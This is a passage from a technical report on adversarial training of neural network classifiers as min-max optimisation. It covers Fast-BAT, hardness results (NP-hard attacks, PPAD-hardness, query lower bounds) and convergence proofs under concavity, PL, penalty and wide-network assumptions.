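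Fast-BAT, a method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, gets round both problems by giving the attacker an easier task. Bi-level optimisation is the general name for minimising one function whose inputs include the solution of another optimisation problem. In Fast-BAT, the attacker maximises a linear approximation of the loss around a starting point z, minus a quadratic penalty for moving away from z:

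$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x+z,y)\cdot(\delta-z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|^2$$

The penalty supplies the curvature that the ReLU network lacks, and the problem has a unique, explicit solution:

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\!\left(z+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_xL(\theta,x+z,y)\right)$$

This is a single gradient step of size 1/λ that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. Its derivative with respect to θ is (1/λ)∇²ₓθL for the pixels that stay strictly inside the box and zero for the clipped ones. The training step adds the resulting movement term to the usual gradient. In the table above, it corresponds to one unrolled step with λ = 2. The extra computation is modest, because backpropagation can multiply the matrix of mixed derivatives by a vector without computing the full matrix.

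On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy a few percentage points above that of training with one signed step. Their method, Fast-BAT, also avoided catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses. One-step training is prone to this when ε is large. Fast-BAT drops the sign as well as adding the movement term, so the term alone can't account for all of the improvement. The term also matters less as the steps get longer, because with a small λ most pixels end up at ±ε, where the term is zero.

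Differentiating through the attack corrects the gradient of the loss that the attack finds, which may not be the worst-case loss. In the two-peak example, the loss is flat at the top of the lower peak, so if the attack ends there, the movement term is zero and the corrected gradient still leads the wrong way. Because the corrected gradient includes how the attack depends on θ, training can also reduce the reported loss by making the attack worse. That may explain the disappointing results that Goodfellow and colleagues had with differentiable attacks.

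## Proofs of how hard the min-max problem is

The training loop relies on an attack that finds the worst allowed change, or comes close. For ReLU networks in general, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee finding the worst change unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

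### A logic puzzle inside a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would prove P = NP. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) concludes that, for some network parameters, finding the worst change to the input within a box is NP-hard.

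The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not a" is 1 − a. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three terms in a clause, one hidden unit is enough to compute

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. The sum over n clauses equals n only if the assignment satisfies every clause.

An attacker can choose fractional inputs. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to rule this out with an extra component, ReLU(τ − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + τ) for a small τ, whose output must lie between 0 and τ. But this component outputs 0 at a = ½, which is allowed, so the proof as printed has a gap. An easy repair is to subtract a penalty of c·(a − ReLU(2a − 1)) from the sum for each input a, which is c times the distance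 from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. If c is larger than n, moving a fractional input to the nearer of 0 and 1 always raises the sum, because the penalty falls by more than the clause terms can. The sum is then largest when every input is 0 or 1, and its maximum is the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

If this sum is the network's score for a wrong label, the data point is a grey image with every pixel at ½, and ε = ½, then an attack that always found the worst change would solve 3-SAT. Larger weights in the first layer give the same result for a smaller ε.

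PGD does badly on this network. Every corner of the box is a local maximum, so with k variables there are 2ᵏ local maxima. From a random start, PGD moves each pixel to the nearer end of its range, so it effectively picks a random assignment. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so with 100 clauses PGD reaches a score of 87.5 on average, even if the true maximum is 100.

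The lemma of Sinha and colleagues says that bad parameters exist, and the construction chooses them so that an attack can get stuck at any corner. Training a network on photographs might never produce similar parameters. NP-hardness also concerns how the running time grows across all networks, so it doesn't rule out an attack that works well on the networks people actually train. Sinha and colleagues took the result as a warning about FGSM and PGD, and as a reason to prefer smooth activations, which make a milder version of the attacker's problem tractable.

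Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is also NP-hard in general, but people can train networks without finding it. A mediocre local minimum in θ is still a usable network with a known loss. When an attack finds a local maximum in δ, however, we can't tell from its output how far the loss there is below the global maximum.

### Going round in circles

Even without any such traps, two players who adapt to each other can fail to settle. In the earlier example f(x, y) = xy, here written F(θ, δ) = θδ, the players spiral outwards because simultaneous steps of size α give

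$$(\theta-\alpha\delta)^2+(\delta+\alpha\theta)^2=(1+\alpha^2)(\theta^2+\delta^2)$$

With a step size of α = 0.1, the distance from the solution at (0, 0) grows by about 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

The function is linear in each of θ and δ, so it is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player. Gradient descent-ascent fails on it even though convex-concave problems are the easy case of min-max optimisation, so non-convexity is not necessary for failure.

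Small changes to the method give quite different results on the same function. The extragradient method makes a trial step for both players, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then uses them to step from the original point.

| Method, with α = 0.1 and starting at (1, 0) | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step simultaneously | 1.64 |
| The players take turns | between 0.97 and 1.03, as at every earlier step |
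| Extragradient | 0.61 |

So the spiral is a defect of one algorithm and doesn't show that the problem is hard. The adversarial training loop avoids it here by completing the maximization over δ before each update to θ. If δ must lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|, and descent from θ = 1 with steps of 0.1 reaches 0 in ten steps and stays within 0.1 of it afterwards.

To show that *every* algorithm struggles, one needs a proof about the problem itself, and first a definition of what counts as solving it.

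### Which solution adversarial training seeks

In ordinary minimisation, the possible solutions are global minima, local minima and stationary points, and each kind includes the one before (at least away from the edges of the allowed set). The corresponding kinds of solution to min-max problems do not nest as neatly. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, trace much of the confusion to the order of play. Many earlier papers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone, which is a notion from games where both players move at once. In adversarial training, however, the attacker responds after the defender has fixed the network.

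*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example of how much the order of moves can matter. Let F(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)² be the loss, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The defender chooses θ to minimize the loss, and the attacker chooses δ to maximize it. If the attacker moves second, the defender's best choice is θ = ½, and the loss is ¼. If the defender moves second, it copies δ and the loss is 0. Swapping "min" and "max" in the training objective would therefore describe a defender who can change the network after seeing the attack.

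The same function separates the solution concepts:

| Concept | Meaning | For (θ − δ)² |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither player gains by deviating alone | None |
| Global min-max point | δ is a maximiser at θ, and θ minimises φ | (½, 0) and (½, 1) |
| Local min-max point | δ is a local maximiser, and θ is a local minimum of the worst-case loss when the attacker must stay in a small neighbourhood of δ, however small | None |
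| Stationary point of F | Neither player has a first-order improvement | Every pair with θ = δ |
| Stationary point of φ | No direction lowers φ to first order | θ = ½ |

Jin and colleagues proposed the table's definition of a local min-max point. They proved that a global min-max point exists whenever F is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, but that it may be neither a local min-max point nor a stationary point of F. At (½, 0), for instance, lowering θ reduces F if δ stays fixed, but it raises φ.

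The goal of adversarial training is a global minimum of φ, though a stationary point of φ would be acceptable, as in ordinary training. A stationary point of F can be much worse. For example, both gradients vanish at (0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0 only because the attacker's choice minimizes the loss it is trying to maximize. The worst-case loss at θ = 0.3 is 0.49. Most of the hardness proofs concern stationary points of F, which affects how much they imply about training.

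### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

Daskalakis and colleagues first considered the Nash equilibrium, which they call a min-max point. Deciding whether a function has one is NP-hard, even if the function is smooth and a fixed error is allowed. They therefore studied a weaker condition, in which neither player can gain more than τ by moving a distance of at most r.

Whether such a pair exists depends on r. Suppose the slope of F is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, and let τ = 0.01. For r below 0.01, every pair qualifies, because F can't change by more than 0.01 over so short a distance. For r up to √(2τ) ≈ 0.14, a suitable pair always exists. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point it doesn't move. One step of gradient descent-ascent, clipped to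 the allowed set, is such a map, and at its fixed point neither player has a first-order improvement. For much larger r, a pair may not exist, and deciding whether one does is again NP-hard.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The complexity class PPAD captures problems of this kind, where a solution must exist but may be hard to find. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, uses a graph with 2ᴺ nodes. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow, so the graph consists of lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and previous node. Given a node where a line starts, the task is to find another end of a line, which must exist because the line has to stop somewhere. The obvious method is to follow the arrows, but for N = 100 the line may have about 10³⁰ nodes, and following it at a billion steps per second would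 take some 40 trillion years.

A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve End-of-the-Line, and PPAD-complete if it is also in the class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with a finite list of moves is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding approximate local solutions of non-convex min-max problems is PPAD-complete too. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack efficient algorithms, just as nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but decades of work on equilibria and fixed points have not produced one.

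Why does the same argument not condemn ordinary gradient descent, which also looks for a point where its own step leads nowhere? Descent on a single function keeps a record of its progress. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, a step of size 1/β lowers the function by at least ‖gradient‖²/(2β). The function can fall only so far, so the gradient must drop to length τ within

$$\frac{2\beta\,(\text{starting value}-\text{minimum})}{\tau^2}$$

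steps. If β = 10, the total possible fall is 2 and τ = 0.1, this gives 4,000 steps, regardless of the number of parameters and of how non-convex the function is.

When the players have opposite goals, the function value goes up and down and no longer measures progress. In the θδ example, with both players restricted to −1 and 1, the value at (1, 1) is 1. The defender switches to θ = −1, which lowers the value to −1, and the attacker responds with δ = −1, which raises it back to 1. The defender then returns to θ = 1 and the attacker to δ = 1, so they are back where they started, although every move was an improvement for the player who made it. If both players were minimising, this cycle would be impossible because the value would have to fall at every move. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that, in a min-max problem, the function values along a long path of improvements may therefore not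 reveal how much of the path remains, which is what a proof of hardness needs.

### Constraints that fit adversarial training

The 2020 theorem has a gap from the point of view of adversarial training. It requires joint constraints, where one player's choice restricts what the other may do. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that makes the role of these constraints easy to see. Let G be a field of arrows whose resting points are hard to find, and let

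$$F(\theta,\delta)=(\theta-\delta)\cdot G(\theta)$$

If the constraints force θ and δ to stay close to each other, the defender's descent direction and the attacker's ascent direction are both approximately −G(θ). A point where neither player moves is then a resting point of G, so finding one solves the hard problem. Without the constraints, θ and δ can drift apart and the argument fails.

In adversarial training, an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε whatever the network's weights are. This is a product constraint, meaning each player has its own set of allowed choices. Whether the problem was still hard under this constraint remained an open question for over five years.

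*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the question by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from a box. Such proofs usually make one player imitate the other, but that doesn't work here because the players have opposite aims. If one gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. The proof instead combines two PPAD-hard problems.

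The outer problem is a circuit whose nodes should take the values 0 and 1. Each player picks a block of numbers for each node, and the node counts as 1 if the two blocks are far apart and as 0 if they are close. The inner problem, a field of arrows like G, is built into every node. Any stationary point solves at least one of these two hard problems. If all the gates of the circuit work correctly, the node values solve the outer problem. Otherwise, at some node the players are close together when they should be far apart. Their closeness then does what the joint constraint did before, and their position gives a solution to the inner problem.

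The remaining obstacle is that later gates in the circuit disturb the players' incentives at earlier nodes. Bernasconi and Castiglioni handle this by giving each node n copies of the hidden problem, each with a different guess at the correction for this disturbance. The disturbance grows only about as fast as log n, while the guesses can cover a wider range, so some copies have nearly the right correction.

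Bernasconi and Castiglioni also argue that min-max training is difficult because descent-ascent has no quantity that falls at every step. They call the common explanation, that the problem is non-convex, "unsatisfactory", since stationary points of a non-convex function are quite tractable to find when there is only one player.

I think the evidence supports this with one qualification.

Comparing the known bounds shows that non-convexity still matters when combined with the players' opposed aims. In these bounds, each player has its own constraints, τ is the accuracy, d is the number of variables, and a query is one evaluation of the function and its gradient.

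| Problem | Queries that find an approximate stationary point |
|---|---|
| Minimisation, non-convex | About 1/τ² |
| Min-max, convex in θ and concave in δ | Polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| Min-max, non-convex in θ and concave in δ | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| Min-max, non-convex in θ and non-concave in δ | Exponential in d in the worst case, even if 1/τ is only polynomial in d |

If the attacker's problem is concave, the defender's non-convexity adds little difficulty. The min-max problem becomes much harder when the attacker's problem is non-concave as well, as it is in adversarial training.

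### Counting gradient queries

The last row of the table comes from *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026). PPAD-hardness rules out efficient algorithms only if PPAD problems have none, but a query bound needs no such assumption. It treats the function as a black box and counts how many times an algorithm must query it, allowing unlimited computation between queries. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved an exponential bound under joint constraints. But their bound also holds when F is concave in δ, a case that the table lists as tractable for separate constraints, so the hardness must have come from the joint constraints. The new bound holds without joint constraints, and it applies to any method that uses only values and gradients of F, including every variant of gradient descent-ascent.

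Even simple functions can be hard. In June 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that PPAD-hardness persists for sums of terms such as θ₁δ₂ or θ₁θ₃, with each variable in at most three terms. Such a function looks hardly more complicated than θδ, but products of two of the defender's own variables, or two of the attacker's, make it non-convex and non-concave. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached PPAD-completeness for quadratic functions at the same time. It also notes that the proofs require the accuracy to become finer as the number of variables grows. Whether a fixed, coarse accuracy is easier to reach remains open, and training may need only a coarse solution.

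The min-max problem can be hard even when each player controls only one number. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues proved that any deterministic algorithm for this case needs on the order of 1/√τ queries in the worst case, where τ is the error tolerance. Making τ a hundred times smaller therefore requires at least about ten times as many queries, whereas a method that converged as fast as bisection would need only a few more. They also proved that the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD whose model problem is End-of-the-Line with a counter that rises along each line. These results have little bearing on training, because a fine grid solves the two-variable problem in time polynomial in 1/τ, and networks aren't trained to twenty decimal places.

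### From the theorems to the training loop

These results all concern the worst function in a large class. A network's loss on photographs may not resemble a function that encodes a circuit, and convergence can be guaranteed for some problems with extra structure. For example, *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, 2020) identifies a class of non-convex, non-concave problems on which a version of the extragradient method converges.

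The theorems also show that it is hard to find a stationary point of F, a pair (θ, δ) that neither player's gradient step would change. Adversarial training discards δ after every update and needs only a θ with low worst-case loss. A stationary point of F can have a high worst-case loss, as (0.3, 0.3) does, so failing to find one doesn't necessarily hurt the defender.

The query bounds also do not cover algorithms that can use a reliable attack. They count queries for values and gradients of F, and a maximiser is much more informative than either. Jin and colleagues proved that, for smooth F, gradient descent with an attack that always comes close to the maximum approaches a stationary point of φ, up to an error that depends on how far the attack falls short. With such an attack, the outer problem is about as tractable as ordinary non-convex training. The remaining obstacle is the inner maximisation,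 which is NP-hard for some networks but may be much easier for those that training produces.

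## Convergence proofs for special cases

Convergence proofs assume either conditions on the inner maximisation that guarantee a simple search will solve it, or conditions on the network and the data. Most of these conditions do not hold for image classifiers, and some fail even for a linear classifier.

### A concave inner problem

If the loss F(θ, δ) is concave in δ, the attack can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) analyses the simplest algorithm for this case, which repeatedly takes one descent step on θ and one ascent step on δ at the same time. Unlike the training loop, it keeps δ from one update to the next, so δ lags behind θ. To keep the lag small, the step size for θ has to be much smaller than the one for δ, hence the name two-timescale descent-ascent.

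The earlier example F(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, shows the effect of this. The worst-case loss is |θ|. Suppose both players start at 1. If both use a step size of 0.1, θ ends up swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1 forever. With step sizes of 0.01 for θ and 1 for δ, θ reaches zero after 100 steps and then swings between about −0.11 and 0.11. The attacker's δ still swings between −1 and 1, so the pair never settles, but the worst-case loss stays small.

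To state a rate, one has to say when θ counts as nearly stationary. A small gradient is too strict a test if φ has kinks: the slope of |θ| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution itself. Lin and Jordan's team therefore used the Moreau envelope, which rounds off the kinks:

$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta)=\min_w\left\{\varphi(w)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|w-\theta\|^2\right\},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

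Here β bounds how fast the gradient of F can change. In the example, β = 1 and the envelope of |θ| is θ² near zero, so its gradient has length at most τ when |θ| ≤ τ/2. In general, a small envelope gradient means θ is close to a point where φ has a small subgradient. The guarantee applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, and the last iterate may be worse.

The rate is much better if F is strongly concave in δ, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere. The attacker then has a single best change, which moves at most κ = β/μ times as fast as θ, and φ has an ordinary gradient. The table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach accuracy τ. The "best possible" columns come from lower bounds for broad classes of gradient methods. The best known algorithms match these bounds, up to logarithmic factors in some cases.

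| Problem | Exact gradients, simple method | Exact gradients, best possible | Noisy gradients, simple method | Noisy gradients, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary non-convex minimisation | 1/τ² | 1/τ² | 1/τ⁴ | 1/τ⁴ |
| Min-max, strongly concave in δ | κ²/τ² | √κ/τ² | κ³/τ⁴ | κ/τ⁴ |
| Min-max, concave in δ | 1/τ⁶ | 1/τ³ | 1/τ⁸ | 1/τ⁶ |

*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves the two lower bounds for the concave case, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) proves the one for noisy gradients in the strongly concave case. With noisy gradients and τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, ordinary training needs about 10⁴ gradients, the best method for a concave inner problem needs 10⁶, and two-timescale descent-ascent needs 10⁸. Variance reduction, which reuses earlier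 gradients to cancel noise, can lower the 1/τ⁴ of ordinary training to 1/τ³ under a stronger smoothness assumption. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (Song and Xu, 2026) shows that it can't remove the 1/τ⁶ in the concave case.

The size of the perturbation set matters too. For exact gradients, *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound proportional to

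$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta_0}{\tau^2}\left(1+\frac{\beta D}{\tau}\right)$$

where Δ₀ is how far φ can fall from its starting value and D is the diameter of the perturbation set. The paper also gives a matching upper bound. If D is below τ/β, the min-max problem therefore costs no more than ordinary minimisation, up to a constant.

Adversarial training of neural networks does not have a concave inner maximisation, although Lin and colleagues name it as a typical problem that does. Even for a linear classifier, the logistic loss is convex in δ. The linear case is easy only because the attacker can instead minimise the margin, which is linear in δ. With a hidden layer, the margin is generally neither convex nor concave in δ. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) extended the analysis to non-smooth functions in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, but still assume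 concavity.

The attacker's problem becomes concave if the attacker chooses non-negative weights p₁, …, p_N, summing to 1, for a finite list of changes δ₁, …, δ_N. The objective p₁F(θ, δ₁) + … + p_N F(θ, δ_N) is linear in the weights and therefore concave, and its maximum is the largest loss on the list. The guarantee covers only the changes on the list. Razaviyayn and colleagues use this method for problems in wireless communication.

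If every allowed perturbation lies within a distance r of a sampled one, the largest sampled loss falls short of the maximum loss φ by an amount of order r. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* reduces this error to order r² by adding to each sampled loss the increase guaranteed by one more gradient step. The method does not require concavity, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. For the box around an MNIST image, at least 2⁷⁸⁴ samples, or about 10²³⁶, are needed to have one within ε/2 of every point. The paper's experiments use a toy problem and logistic regression on two small data sets.

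### Steep wherever the attack falls short

Concavity is more than a search needs. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, replaced it with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which for the attacker's problem reads

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\delta F(\theta,\delta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\bigl(\varphi(\theta)-F(\theta,\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{for every }\delta$$

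Under the PŁ condition, the loss must be steeper the further it is below its maximum, so gradient ascent can stop only at a global maximum. The function −δ² − 3 sin²δ, for example, satisfies this condition but isn't concave. The loss may have many maximisers, but Nouiehed and colleagues proved that they all give the same gradient with respect to θ, and that this is the gradient of φ. φ therefore has none of the kinks that make the descent corollary of Mądry and colleagues false.

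Like PGD training, the algorithm takes K ascent steps on δ and then one descent step on θ. It starts each new search from the last δ it found. Each ascent step shrinks the remaining gap by a constant factor, so K needs to grow only as log(1/τ). About 1/τ² descent steps suffice, which matches the rate of ordinary gradient descent up to the logarithmic factor from the ascent steps.

Adversarial training doesn't fit these assumptions. The proof requires an attacker who can choose any δ, but an attacker without a limit could replace the image with a different one. The PŁ condition also fails for simple networks. In the earlier example with a single ReLU, the loss is flat at δ = 0 but higher at δ = 1. Nouiehed and colleagues point out that the PŁ condition is known to hold for over-parameterised deep networks, but those results describe the training loss as a function of the parameters, while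 the attacker controls the pixels.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, worked out exactly how the number of steps grows when the method saves computation by taking one noisy ascent step per descent step, with a fixed ratio between the two step sizes. The number is of order κ²/τ² + κ⁴σ²/τ⁴, where σ² is the variance of the gradients. The attacker's step size has to be larger than the defender's by a factor of order κ². With a ratio of a smaller order, the method can fail to reach a stationary point even if the gradients are exact. A variant called Smoothed-AGDA, which adds a penalty for moving θ away from a running average of its past values, needs only about κ/τ² + κ²σ²/τ⁴ steps. For κ = 100, this makes the noise term 10,000 times smaller. These requirements arise because δ lags behind θ, so they don't apply to a loop that runs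 a full attack before every update.

### Charging the attacker for every change

Sinha and colleagues changed the objective so that the inner problem becomes strongly concave. Their attacker has no box and pays for the size of each change:

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta)=\max_\delta\left\{F(\theta,\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\right\}$$

Suppose that the gradient of F with respect to δ changes at a rate of at most β. For any two changes δ and δ′,

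$$F(\theta,\delta')\;\le\;F(\theta,\delta)+\nabla_\delta F(\theta,\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|^2$$

The penalty satisfies the corresponding formula exactly, with γ in place of β. Subtracting it gives, for the penalised loss G,

$$G(\delta')\;\le\;G(\delta)+\nabla G(\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta)-\frac{\gamma-\beta}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|^2$$

When γ > β, the attacker's penalised problem is strongly concave with μ = γ − β, because the penalty curves it downwards more than the loss can curve it upwards. The problem then has a single maximiser, which gradient ascent finds quickly, and Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of φ_γ. Sinha and colleagues proved that SGD approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the same rate as in ordinary non-convex training. If each attack falls short of its maximum by at most e, the bound on the average squared gradient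 has an extra term proportional to e/(γ − β), which doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The condition γ > β limits how large the changes can be. At the maximiser, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so ∇δF = γδ and the change has length ‖∇δF‖/γ, which is less than ‖∇δF‖/β. For the two-pixel classifier with w = (2, −1), β is ‖w‖²/4 = 1.25. At the data point (1, 1), the worst penalised change has length 0.73 for γ = 2 and 0.07 for γ = 10. Defending against larger changes requires a smaller γ, but the proof no longer applies once γ falls below β. Sinha and colleagues say that their method then becomes a heuristic like the others.

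The proof does not cover ReLU networks for any γ, because their slope jumps at kinks and so no finite β exists. For instance, |δ| − (γ/2)δ² has two equal maxima, at 1/γ and −1/γ, for every γ. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which resemble ReLUs but have no kinks. With the γ they chose for MNIST, the attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The trained network was at least 99% accurate on unaltered test images. Against imperceptible changes, it matched or beat networks trained with FGSM and PGD, but it did worse than they did against large changes.

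Changing a constant also doesn't turn the penalised objective into the min-max objective. A penalty lowers the attacker's objective by an amount that depends on the size of the change, so the attacker can move some images further than others, while a box constraint sets the same limit for every image.

The theory of two-timescale descent-ascent does hold for this problem, at least with smooth activations and a large enough γ. Lin and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It reached higher test accuracy in a given time than a loop with 20 ascent steps per update. The two-timescale runs also used a step size for θ that was 20 times smaller, so the number of ascent steps may not explain the whole difference.

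### Measuring how well an attack has converged

With the original box, an attack needs some other test of whether it has finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With g for the gradient of the loss at the attacked input, it asks how much the attacker could still gain if the loss were linear from there on:

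$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in\Delta}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

The value is never negative. It is zero if, for each pixel, either the loss has zero gradient or the pixel is already at the limit of its allowed range in the direction that increases the loss.

Reaching c = 0 doesn't show that the attack found the worst change. In the one-input network from the start of the report, the loss at the data point has slope 0.119 and the attacker can move x by 1, so c = 0.119. At x = 2, where PGD stops, c = 0, although the loss at x = 0 is more than twice as high. The value of c is also small for any attack on a network with tiny input gradients.

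Wang and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for training with attacks that satisfy c(δ) ≤ c:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{B\,\Delta_0}{T}}+\frac{2M^2c}{\mu}$$

Here φ is the average worst-case loss over the training data, σ² bounds the noise in its gradient, B bounds how fast that gradient changes, and M bounds how fast the gradient with respect to θ changes as δ changes. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from the imperfect attacks.

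The theorem assumes that the loss is μ-strongly concave in δ over the whole box. The error term comes from this assumption, which implies that an attack with FOSC value c lies within √(c/μ) of the only maximiser, so its gradient is off by at most M√(c/μ). But the assumption also excludes the suboptimal local maxima that make the inner problem hard. Wang and colleagues justify it by citing Sinha and colleagues, whose argument relies on a penalty that the box objective lacks. ReLU networks violate the assumption, since their cross-entropy loss is convex in the input within each region where the network is linear.

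The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and sorted the attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell almost linearly as FOSC decreased. They then replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout.

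A method based on this, called dynamic training, stops running PGD on an image once its FOSC value drops below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls to zero by the hundredth pass, so the attacks start weak and get stronger. In the table, "curriculum" training instead increases the number of PGD steps over time, and the last column uses PGD on a different loss, due to Carlini and Wagner.

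| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |

On a much wider network, dynamic training improved robust accuracy over the published result of Mądry and colleagues by 2.9 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.5 points under the Carlini-Wagner loss, which wasn't used in training. These gains are modest, but the experiments suggest that early updates don't need accurate maximisers. The theorem can't explain why weak early attacks would help, because a larger c only worsens its bound. Wang and colleagues suspect that starting with very hard examples hinders the network from learning useful features.

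### Very wide networks and two-layer networks

Some proofs use properties of the network instead of assuming a well-behaved inner problem. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai et al., 2019) uses neural tangent kernel theory, in which the parameters of a very wide network barely move during training. The output is then almost linear in θ, which makes the loss almost convex in θ.

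Their treatment of the attack borrows from online learning, the study of decisions against a changing sequence of losses. Let δₜ be the change that the attack returns at step t, and let θ* be the most robust network within reach. For convex losses, gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed choice, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}F(\theta_t,\delta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t}F(\theta^*,\delta_t)+\text{small}\;\le\;\varphi(\theta^*)+\text{small}$$

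The second inequality holds because no allowed change can raise the loss of θ* above φ(θ*). Gao and colleagues also showed that φ(θ*) is close to zero for a wide enough network, so training drives the loss under attack towards zero.

The argument works for any attack, even a useless one that always returns δ = 0, so it bounds the loss only against the attack used in training. A stronger attack might still succeed. The proof also requires an unrealistic width. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) states that the proof needs smooth activations and a width exponential in the input dimension. It adds that a 2020 proof by Zhang and colleagues covers ReLU networks of polynomial width but does not analyse the attack either.

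Mianjy and Arora also analysed the attack, for two-layer networks of any width. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive number α instead of replacing them with zero, so a unit's output always changes with its input. Training adjusts only the hidden layer.

They also changed the loss that the attack maximises, from log(1 + exp(−z)) to its reflection, −log(1 + exp(z)), where z is the margin. Both losses fall as z rises, so the worst change to an image is the same for both, but their gradients differ. The usual loss is almost flat when the network is confidently right, which is when the attack has to reduce the margin most. The reflected loss is steep there and flattens out once the predicted label has flipped. In their experiments, the switch made little difference to how well the trained networks performed.

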